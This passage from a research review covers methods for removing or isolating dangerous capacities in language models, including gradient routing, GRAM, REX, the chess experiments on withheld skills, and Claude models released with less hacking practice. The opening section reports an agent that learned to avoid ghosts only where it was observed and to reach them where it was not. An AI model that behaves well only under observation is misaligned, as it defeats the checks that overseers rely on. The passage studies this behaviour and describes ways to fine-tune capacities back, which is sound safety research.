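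Routing can also target behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid to walk to squares marked "diamond" and avoid those marked "ghost". Only some squares were under observation, where training could check which kind the agent had reached, and the agent could tell which squares these were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid observed ghosts and walk to nearby unobserved ones. Ofria's organisms similarly copied slowly only in his test. Routing put the two behaviours in separate modules. The diamond module, used alone with 5% of squares under observation, did about as well as other methods with 30%. The task is tiny, and Cloud and colleagues warn that in general an agent may not behave coherently once a module is removed.

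### Biology in a model trained on Wikipedia

The original version of gradient routing wastes a lot of training because a mask in the middle of the network also cuts off the signal to earlier layers, so unmasked weights learn less too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) calculate all the gradients normally, then discard those for the weights that dangerous text should not change.

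Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (parts that pass information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 other units for biology. Training on biology articles changed only the weights in these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change all the weights. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

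They compared this model with two filtered ones. A weak filter dropped only biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. For each model, they calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

| Subject | Routing | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% less | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% less | 7% less | 67% less |
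| General subjects | 5% less | 10% more | 15% more |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects because they trained for just as long, with more general text replacing what the filters had removed.

Routing removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it reduced performance in neighbouring subjects far more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues instead compare the models at equal performance in those subjects, and at any given level the routed model was worse at biology than the filtered ones. A developer who mainly wants to keep medicine and chemistry would still prefer the weak filter.

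To test how easily each model could recover its biology ability, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned it on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The routed and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, about two-thirds as much biology as the whole training set contained. Part of the routed model's resistance came from being slightly worse in general. When they started from a weakly filtered model with the same general performance as the routed model, the two took about equally long to recover.

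The complete model was a poor product for trusted users. It was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less computation, probably because so few weights were available to learn the subject. In a looser variant, training on biology could also change some of the shared weights, and the complete model was as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 30% less computation. After the deletion, the looser variant was as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 88% less computation, compared with 99% less for the strict version. Letting training on biology change the shared weights therefore gives trusted users a better model but leaves more knowledge of biology in the model everyone else uses.

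Missing labels did much less damage to routing than they do to filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to be deleted, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, routing slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model's English at the end of training was about as good as a filtered model's after 80% of its training.

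### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core block, which is always on, and a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whatever is switched on, so a developer can switch any combination of subjects on or off after training. The kind of text in each training batch determines which weights change:

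| Batch | Switched on | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything switched on |
| Sensitive subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core and other shared weights sometimes |

Adding a random module to some general batches teaches the core to work equally well with and without modules.

To measure the results, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio:

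compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ that model's full training

Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps, and its loss on some subject reaches 2.10 at step 6,000 and 2.00 at the end. A reduced model with a loss of 2.10 then has a compute ratio of 0.6. It still has most of the ordinary model's final skill, not just 60% of it, because training improves a model quickly at first and slowly later. The ratio can also exceed 1, because Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the ordinary model's losses and extend it past the end of training.

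They first tested GRAM on children's stories with 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared it with separate filtered models, with add-on adapters (small sets of weights trained after the main model is finished and frozen), and with an unlearning method applied after training:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
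| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-on adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely undid the unlearning.

GRAM still scored far above zero on the removed topics. When it kept its module for alien encounters and lost the one for deadlines, its ratio on deadline stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the model trained without deadline stories. As with that model, most of GRAM's score probably came from training on other stories. Its slightly lower ratio does not mean that GRAM removed more, since its core was also slightly worse at everything else.

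The models' stories show that the modules held topic-specific content, while the core held the general ability to tell a story. One prompt was about a boy with ten minutes left before a big event. With its deadline module, GRAM wrote about a clock ticking down. Without it, the model continued with a festival and fireworks, in ordinary sentences and with no hurry. Another prompt was about a boy who hears a strange whirring before dawn. Without its alien module, the model wrote about tiny robots in the fields instead of a spaceship.

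The developer can choose how strictly to isolate a topic. In the main story experiment, batches on a sensitive topic changed the core 30% of the time. When Roland and colleagues lowered this rate to zero, the ratio for removed topics fell to 0.69, but general stories also fell to 0.90 and kept topics to 0.88. When they raised the rate to 100%, general stories reached 0.97 and kept topics 1.04. Removed topics, however, rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning.

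### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Because the core data included general scientific papers, a module could not score well merely by learning what a paper looks like.

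GRAM did nearly as well on general text as a model trained on everything, and about as well as the filtered models on both kept and removed subjects. With its virology module on, it reached a ratio of about 0.98 in virology. Training it took as much computation as one ordinary training run, a fifth of what the filtered models needed.

To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each reduced model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens per subject, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while the unlearned model regained most of what it had lost. But half a million tokens is 1.3% of the full model's training data on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover more, even from a filtered model.

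Add-on adapters did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, so a developer with accurate labels may not need gradient routing. GRAM combined subjects better. Its virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, while the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When half the training data for a 400-million-weight model was unlabeled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

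As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtered models and GRAM fell further behind on the removed subjects, while general performance held up. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models also learn more that is specific to a subject, which a reduced model cannot get from the core data.

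Resistance to fine-tuning also seemed to grow with model size, but the evidence for this is weaker. The attacker always got half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject but about 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues also trained each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in how they combined batches, so that result is weak evidence about the trend.

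### Adding a removable part to a finished model

GRAM must be designed in from the start, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the training companies do after pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move dangerous knowledge within already trained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small blocks called experts and a router picks a few for each token.

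Their method, REX, finds the experts in each layer that dangerous text uses more than ordinary text does, and adds copies of eight of them. In further training, dangerous text changes only the copies and the router, while ordinary text has to manage without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU to what is left. These are the results for hazardous biology in Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights:

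| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the copies removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen experts from another model, its score in hazardous biology hardly changed, so the loss was not simply due to the model being smaller. Putting the copies back after RMU raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which gives trusted users nearly the full capacity.

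The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out. It brought the reduced model back to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. A second model went from 64.3% to 29.6% with RMU and back to 64.6% with fine-tuning. In a third, fine-tuning undid about 60% of RMU's effect. These results suggest that deleting the copies removed some knowledge permanently, while RMU mostly suppressed the rest.

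Jin and colleagues report that REX alone preserves the removal under later fine-tuning, citing 42.8%. That figure applies when the developer fine-tunes the model with the copies in place and deletes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the reduced model has no copies to absorb the new learning, so 63.0% is a better guide to what they could reach, and they could probably exceed that with biology texts.

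Scores again fell most in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the three models' scores. The second model scored 85.8% in these subjects after RMU alone and 68.2% after the full method.

### Whether every ability has a separate place

Some abilities in a network may share weights with the useful task, just as the secretion genes in Frénoy's experiment overlapped with genes for metabolism. Deleting those weights would harm the useful task too.

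In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested whether deleting a few attention heads can make a model better at a task. They deleted each head alone, took the ten most promising, tried every combination of up to three, and then measured the best combination on new questions. Scores improved in all 12 pairings of a model and a task, mostly by one to six percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

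These gains show that a few heads can interfere with a task, but not that a dangerous ability is confined to a few heads. The explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer involves a head that two tasks share. They analysed a very simple attention model that learns two tasks with one input in common. Task A should ignore the input, and task B should multiply it by, say, 2. A model that cannot treat the tasks differently does best by multiplying by 1, which is wrong by 1 on both. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Deleting the head makes task A perfect and doubles the error on task B. They do not claim that this happened in the language models.

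Earlier work found that deleting a few carefully chosen attention heads can ruin a model's performance on one task while largely sparing unrelated ones. Other work found that tracing where a model seems to store a fact does not reliably identify the best place to edit that fact. A developer who has located an ability therefore still has to delete it and measure what else changes.

Training a model with a removable part may avoid the need to find where the ability is stored, because the training creates a place for it. The results give this some support. GRAM, which separated subjects from the start, came close to filtering, whereas REX was applied to a finished model, and most of the hazardous knowledge lay outside the experts it deleted. However, the models, data and tests were too different for a fair comparison. Comparing a mixture-of-experts model trained with a removable part against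 an otherwise identical model treated with REX after training would show how much the timing matters.

Neither group of developers claims to have solved entanglement. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and argue only that routing can plausibly improve the tradeoff between removing one and preserving the others. A filter strict enough to keep a model from working out how to make biological weapons might have to remove most of biology, whereas routing could in principle isolate a smaller part. Roland and colleagues write that when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method".

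Removable modules have so far worked mostly for subjects with their own vocabulary. In examples that Roland and colleagues examined, removing a module made the model worse at predicting specialist words such as "fission" but barely affected its predictions of ordinary words. Deception has no specialist vocabulary, so it may be harder to isolate this way. The grid experiment separated two behaviours, walking to one square and walking to another, but these are much simpler than deception.

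Cloud and colleagues suggest that if deleting a module would harm performance too much, the developer could leave it in place and monitor its activity. Strong activity would indicate that the model was using the dangerous capacity.

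## How much of a withheld skill the rest of training supplies

Both GRAM and the filtered models learned a lot about deadline stories from the other stories. Marosi and Antal measured how much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training, and how much practice it then needs to learn what is missing.

### Chess without practice at check

Researchers trained language models to predict the next move in chess games between human players, written as text with one token per move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and has to get the king out of danger. The models received all of these positions and replies as input, but the researchers counted prediction errors on only a chosen fraction of the replies in the training loss. In some runs they counted none, so errors on those moves never changed the weights.

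A larger or longer-trained model usually handles check better, whatever its training left out. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with the same background loss, which is their prediction error on all other positions. If two models predict ordinary moves equally well but one answers check worse, the likely cause is its missing practice with check. Withholding credit for an equal number of random moves did not delay the skill, so a general loss of practice does not explain the delay.

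The score is the probability a model gives to legal replies, divided by the total it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack. Models with 9.7 million weights that got credit for a tenth of the replies reached a score of 70% only after their background loss had fallen a further 0.40 nats. The delay was similar in models with up to 3 billion weights. A curve fitted to models of up to 431 million weights also predicted the scores of two larger ones, so a developer could estimate such a delay from small models.

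A model that got no credit for its replies to check still learned a good deal about them from other positions. One such model, with 64 million weights, gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But when a position had several legal replies, the one it ranked highest matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for chance. The model had learned which moves were good, and mainly lacked the rule that it must deal with the check.

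In a stricter test, the models trained only on games in which nobody gave check, so their training data contained no replies to check. They ranked legal replies almost as well as ordinary models did, but gave those replies only 45% to 52% of their total probability, compared with 85% to 91% for ordinary models. Playing by their predictions would therefore often lead to an illegal move.

### The support formula

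Marosi and Antal derived a formula for the skill a model loses. It uses odds, the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of a move that exposes the king. They assume that the practice examples and the rest of the data each contribute to the prediction in proportion to their weight. If training gives credit for a fraction f of the examples, the odds are then a mixture:

odds(f) = f × odds with full practice + (1 − f) × odds with no practice

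Dividing by the odds with full practice and taking the logarithm gives:

change in log odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

The number τ is how much the rest of the data contributes to the skill, as a fraction of what the full set of practice examples contributes. When τ is 0.15, all the other positions together contribute 15% as much as the examples of check do. Marosi and Antal calculated τ by comparing a model trained on all the practice examples with one trained on none of them.

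Log odds are measured in logits. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 88% is about 2 and 98% is about 4. Early in training, at a background loss of 2.8 nats, τ was about 0.15. A model with no practice has f = 0, so its log odds change by ln(0.15 / 1.15), a drop of about 2.0 logits. When background loss had fallen to 1.85 nats, τ was about 0.014 and the drop was about 4.3 logits.

A leaky filter makes the loss smaller. If 3% of the examples get through when τ is 0.014, the formula gives a loss of ln(0.044 / 1.014), or 3.1 logits instead of 4.3. The value of τ is close to zero for a fact that nothing else in the data implies, such as the year of an unrelated event.

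These losses apply to a single position. A score pooled over many positions falls by fewer logits, because some positions are so easy that even a large loss barely changes the answer. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of a legal reply in one position and 50% in another. A loss of 2 logits in each lowers these to 93% and 12%. The average falls from 74.5% to 52.5%, a drop of about 1 logit. In the chess experiments, pooling shrank small changes to 55–67% of their size.

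The formula used only results from models with full practice and no practice to predict the pooled results of 15 small models with amounts of practice in between. Its typical error was 0.04 logits. A version without τ was off by 0.92 logits, so the support that τ represents is needed to explain the results. The formula was less accurate for skills in the board game Othello, molecular strings and nested brackets, with errors from about 0.3 to 1.7 logits unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra numbers to the data.

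Much of the support came from related positions, in which the player is not in check but must still avoid moves that would expose the king. Withholding credit in those positions too lowered τ by 63%, whereas withholding it in random groups of positions lowered τ by 19% or 33%, depending on group size. A developer could therefore weaken the support by filtering more broadly, but would also lose more of the neighbouring subjects, as happened with Shilov and colleagues' strict filter.

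### When the practice returns

Marosi and Antal next restored the credit for replies to check and trained each model until it assigned 60% of its probability to legal replies. This took at most 0.10% to 0.78% as many tokens from each model's most advanced saved version as from scratch. In one test, a model with 64 million weights needed about 270,000 tokens, or two training steps, compared with 110 million tokens from scratch. Ordinary models reach well above 60%, so these figures show how much training it takes to acquire most of the skill.

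Including the steps that restarted the optimiser raises the percentages to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The optimiser adjusts the weights using running averages from earlier steps, but the saved versions contained only the weights. Marosi and Antal rebuilt these averages with 50 steps that gave no credit for replies to check. The lower percentages, which exclude those steps, therefore measure how much withheld practice a model needs, while the higher ones are closer to the total computation.

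A trained network may learn almost anything faster than an untrained one, so relearning a withheld skill quickly does not by itself show that the model had nearly learned that skill. To test this, Marosi and Antal invented a control rule in which the right answer in every check was the move the human had played, relabelled according to a fixed scramble. The scrambled rule was exactly as predictable as the real one, and an untrained model needed about the same number of tokens to learn either. But models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

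One small model learned the real rule with about 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, and the scrambled control rule with about 10%. General readiness to learn had therefore cut the number of tokens needed roughly tenfold, and knowing chess cut it by a further factor of almost 13.

The cost of acquiring the skill depended on how far the model had progressed on everything else. At the background loss where an ordinary model would just reach the target, a model without practice needed about 30% of the tokens required from scratch. Beyond that point, the cost in chess followed this rule:

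cost ≈ 30% × 10^(−1.12 × surplus)

The surplus is how many logits above the target an ordinary model would be at the same background loss. A surplus of 2 corresponds to a performance drop of about 0.2%. In the two-step example, the surplus was 1.97 and the measured drop was 0.25%.

Among models that still scored close to the level of a model with no practice, the surplus correctly predicted which of two would be easier to restore 85% of the time. The score did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so a tester could not have learned this from the score.

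### Molecules, capitals and Rust

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a digit marks where a ring closes. When training gave no credit for these closing digits, a model assigned the right digit a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after Marosi and Antal restored the credit, the probability had risen to 36%.

They also withheld credit for naming a country's capital, in models with 7 billion weights. The models could still learn from related text, since training gave credit for naming a country when it came after one of its cities. Starting from their last saved versions, two models reached the target with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens an ordinary model had needed. Starting from versions saved earlier in training, they needed 11% or more, and the three earliest versions did not reach the target in the time allowed. Starting from the last version, learning a scrambled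 list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the real list.

The test with the programming language Rust was closer to ordinary data filtering. A filter removed all but 3% of the Rust material from the training data of another 7-billion-weight model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. Once training resumed on unfiltered text, making up half the difference took the filtered model only 2.1% as many tokens as the unfiltered one had used to reach that accuracy from scratch. Making up nine-tenths of it took 13%.

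The 2.1% figure makes recovery look easier than it was, because the filter had already let some Rust through. Counting that material, the filtered model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered one by the time it closed half the gap. In chess, models that had received credit for 3% of the replies needed a quarter as much further training as models that had received credit for none.

The filtered model also recovered the ability to write working code more slowly than the ability to predict Rust terms. At the start of the recovery, 18% of its attempts at short programs compiled, meaning that the computer accepted them as valid Rust. The model had closed half of the accuracy gap after 9 million tokens, but only 20% of its programs compiled after 126 million. After 500 million, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model after the same further training. Researchers who measure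 recovery only by text prediction may therefore conclude that a skill has returned before the model can use it.

The Rust model was trained on only about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used for a model of similar size. If the chess results carry over, a fully trained model would need a smaller share of the from-scratch training to learn the withheld skill.

### Why the gap widens while closing it gets cheaper

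As models improve, filtering leaves them further behind on the withheld skill, yet a fixed level of that skill becomes cheaper to reach. These findings seem to conflict, but the size of the gap depends partly on how good the unfiltered model has become. An example with invented odds, using the measured values of τ, shows how this works:

| Stage of training | τ | Odds of a legal reply with practice | Odds without practice | Gap |
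|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 | 20 to 1 (95%) | 2.6 to 1 (72%) | 2.0 logits |
| Late | 0.014 | 280 to 1 (99.6%) | 3.9 to 1 (79%) | 4.3 logits |

Both models improve, but the one with practice improves much faster in logits, so the gap on that scale more than doubles. The choice of scale matters because the gap in percentage points shrinks slightly, from 23 to 20.

How hard it is to recover a withheld skill depends on how much the model still has to learn. If two chess players, one strong and one a beginner, had never heard of check and were told that they must always get the king out of it, the strong player could apply the rule at once. The beginner would still have to work out which moves do that.

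The chess models behaved similarly. During the first million tokens after the credit returned, the 64-million-weight model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, but its ranking of the legal replies did not change. Marosi and Antal also recorded the weight change that the returned practice produced in one saved version and added it to later versions from the same run. This raised the probability of a legal reply from 37–48% to 58–65% without further training, so the later versions already had nearly everything else they needed.

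Marosi and Antal argue that this explains two trends Rathi and Radford found in the medical filtering experiment: as models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones, but restoring them took a smaller share of pretraining. The explanation fits, but the two studies used different targets. In chess, Marosi and Antal measured how much training it took to reach a fixed level, whereas Rathi and Radford trained each filtered model until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. That second target gets harder to reach as models grow, and could in principle rise faster than the larger models learn.

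### Whether larger models are easier to restore

That may be what happened with proteins. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each fine-tuning step, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they needed more tokens overall. The share of pretraining needed for recovery therefore rose with model size, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found.

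Part of the conflict comes from how the experiments scaled pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens. If recovery took the same number of tokens at every model size, those tokens would be a shrinking share of pretraining in Rathi and Radford's experiments and a constant share in Maiwald and colleagues'.

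Glarou and Jaggi, who repeated the medical experiment with about 20 tokens of pretraining per weight, report the number of recovery tokens as well as the relative cost. Their results can be set beside those for proteins, with the protein token counts worked out from the reported computation:

| Experiment | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Recovery tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
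| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, token filter | 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.16 million | 0.007% |
| | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 35 million | 315 billion | Up to 130 million | Up to 0.04% |
| | 650 million | 315 billion | 920 to 1,050 million | 0.29% to 0.33% |
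| | 3 billion | 315 billion | 790 to 1,310 million | 0.25% to 0.42% |

With the document filter, the share fell about twelvefold, and growth in pretraining alone accounted for about a ninefold fall. With the token filter, the share fell even though the number of recovery tokens rose, but the largest model's filter was also stricter. A falling share therefore does not mean an attacker needs less data.

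Roland and colleagues use a third measure, in which every model gets the same amount of fine-tuning data. On this measure, the withheld skill looks harder to restore in larger models, partly because that amount is a smaller share of their training data.

The difference in pretraining does not fully explain the results. The protein models needed at least seven times as many recovery tokens at 650 million weights as at 35 million, while the number hardly changed with size for medical models with a document filter. The protein trend is uncertain between the two largest models because their ranges overlap. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they checked the largest model's recovery at only four points.

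The choice of recovery data may explain some of the remaining difference. The unfiltered medical model had learned from web pages, so a filtered model retrained on medical papers could catch up partly by learning their style. That might take about the same amount of text at any model size. The protein attacker could not catch up this way, because the unfiltered protein model had already trained on the same kind of viral sequences.

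The rest of the training data may also contribute less to the withheld skill in protein models than in language models. Maiwald and colleagues' models learned little about one viral family from the others, whereas a medical paper uses a lot of ordinary English, which a model can learn from other text. Rathi and Radford chose the best fine-tuning settings for each model size, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size. With a better rate, the larger protein models might have recovered the skill with less fine-tuning.

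Marosi and Antal's own filtering tests do not settle the question. They removed astronomy, Rust or Chinese from the training data of models with 20 million to 300 million weights. When they restored the material, 11 of the 12 models closed half of the gap using only 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as training from scratch required. This percentage showed no trend with model size.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by training protein and text models at several sizes, once with a fixed number of tokens and once with a number that grows with the model. Each attack would use the best settings for the model it targets, and the text attacker would train on the same kind of documents that the filter had removed. If the number of tokens needed to recover the skill still rose with model size only for proteins, the subject matter would be the most likely cause.

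## Released models whose developers said they reduced a capacity

Researchers built most of the filtered and modular models in the preceding experiments to study them, and trained an ordinary model alongside them to measure what had changed. Companies rarely publish such a comparison when they release a model. When a company says it has reduced a dangerous capacity, outsiders usually have to compare the new model with its predecessor or with a stronger related model, both of which differ from it in many other ways.

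Several of these announcements in 2026 concerned hacking, which overlaps with a skill developers want to improve. Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the launch announcement, it wrote that the model was less advanced at hacking than a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", that is, to lower them more than the model's other abilities. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview while it tested new safeguards against hacking.

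Anthropic did not say that its efforts to reduce the capacity had worked. It also did not describe them, so they could have been suppression, withholding or something else. The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't show whether they worked, because that model was more capable in general.

The previous version, Opus 4.6, makes a better comparison. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer, so Anthropic's efforts to reduce this capacity may have cancelled out a rise in its score. But scores can evidently shift by more than 0.7 points between versions for other reasons. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the score fell from 83.7% to 79.3%, though Anthropic had announced no attempt to make Opus 4.7 worse at searching.

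The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave several models tasks that required breaking into a system to find hidden text. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the hardest tasks, well below Mythos Preview's 68.6% but close to the 52.4% solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Determining whether the developer's efforts to reduce this capacity had any effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

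### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In its July 2026 announcement of Opus 5, it wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. Anthropic apparently withheld only practice on these tasks, since it did not say that it had also removed text about hacking from the pretraining data.

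Both models still improved at hacking. The blog cozypet reports that Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym with its safeguards off, 5.7 points higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic (2026) concluded in the model's system card that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, but that ranking would hold whether or not withholding practice had made any difference. By July, the best models were so close to full marks on CyberGym that Anthropic stopped using it.

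Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on harder tests. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so the results reflect what the models could do:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | About 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
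| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, average share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets one of about 830 starting points in open-source software, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns the lowest mark for making the program misuse its memory and crash, and the top mark for taking control of what the program does next. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier Claude model found and has to turn one into an exploit. ExploitBench is a similar test using flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In CyScenarioBench, the model attacks simulated networks in many steps that depend on one another.

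Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 did but turned far fewer of them into complete exploits. A plausible explanation is that finding a flaw resembles ordinary debugging, which also requires reading code closely and imagining inputs that would break it. Exploiting the flaw may require arranging the program's memory in a particular way and getting past several layers of protection, which ordinary programmers seldom do. In Marosi and Antal's formula, general coding would then supply a large share of the skill of finding flaws and a smaller share of the skill of exploiting them.

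The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. Only OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find flaws, since the Firefox test and ExploitBench provide the flaw. If the remaining OSS-Fuzz targets are very difficult, both models may have reached a ceiling near 80%, which would hide any advantage Mythos 5 has in finding flaws. The counts of 4 and 13 complete exploits are small, although the Firefox results show the same gap with much larger numbers.

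General training also produced much of the models' skill at writing exploits. Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had deliberately trained neither of them on hacking. It closed 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on that test, and 75% on ExploitBench. If a later model without hacking training wrote exploits as well as Mythos 5, leaving out that training would only have delayed the skill.

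According to The Decoder, the UK AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, and it expects this to continue.

### What the difference means for an attacker

Being poor at writing exploits hinders a model only in attacks that need new ones. The UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. This result is less reassuring than Anthropic's own comparison.

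Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Doing Life is a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences. No model had completed it. At its furthest, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average than they did. Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished it.

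The networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords because the UK AISI often finds these in real organisations. An attacker can get far by finding these weaknesses and using them in the right order, without inventing a difficult exploit. This may explain why Opus 5 did so well here and so much worse than Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. But CyScenarioBench also involves planning an attack in stages, and Mythos 5 led there too. The monitoring on CyScenarioBench's networks responds to the attacker, while the UK AISI's only records alarms.

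The UK AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access to them. Withholding hacking practice from the model may therefore have done little to protect small companies. Browser makers have more reason to value this precaution, because attacking a well-maintained browser takes the kind of exploit that Opus 5 less often managed to write.

### Training, data and size

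None of these comparisons isolates the effect of withholding practice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their training and probably in size. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that avoiding hacking practice explains part of the gap but suspects that size also matters. He thinks a larger model gains more on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones. If he is right, Opus 5 might have trailed Mythos 5 in writing exploits even with the same practice.

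The two models seem close in general ability. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, while Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with filters added, scored 161. A difference in general ability therefore probably does not explain the gap in exploitation. But two models can have the same average over many tests and still be good at different things, and a difference in size could produce that pattern as easily as a difference in practice.

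Anthropic withheld hacking practice from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the large improvement between them shows that the policy did not stop progress. It doesn't show how much more progress Opus 5 would have made with practice. Measuring that would require comparing it with a second Opus 5 of the same size, given the same training plus the hacking tasks.

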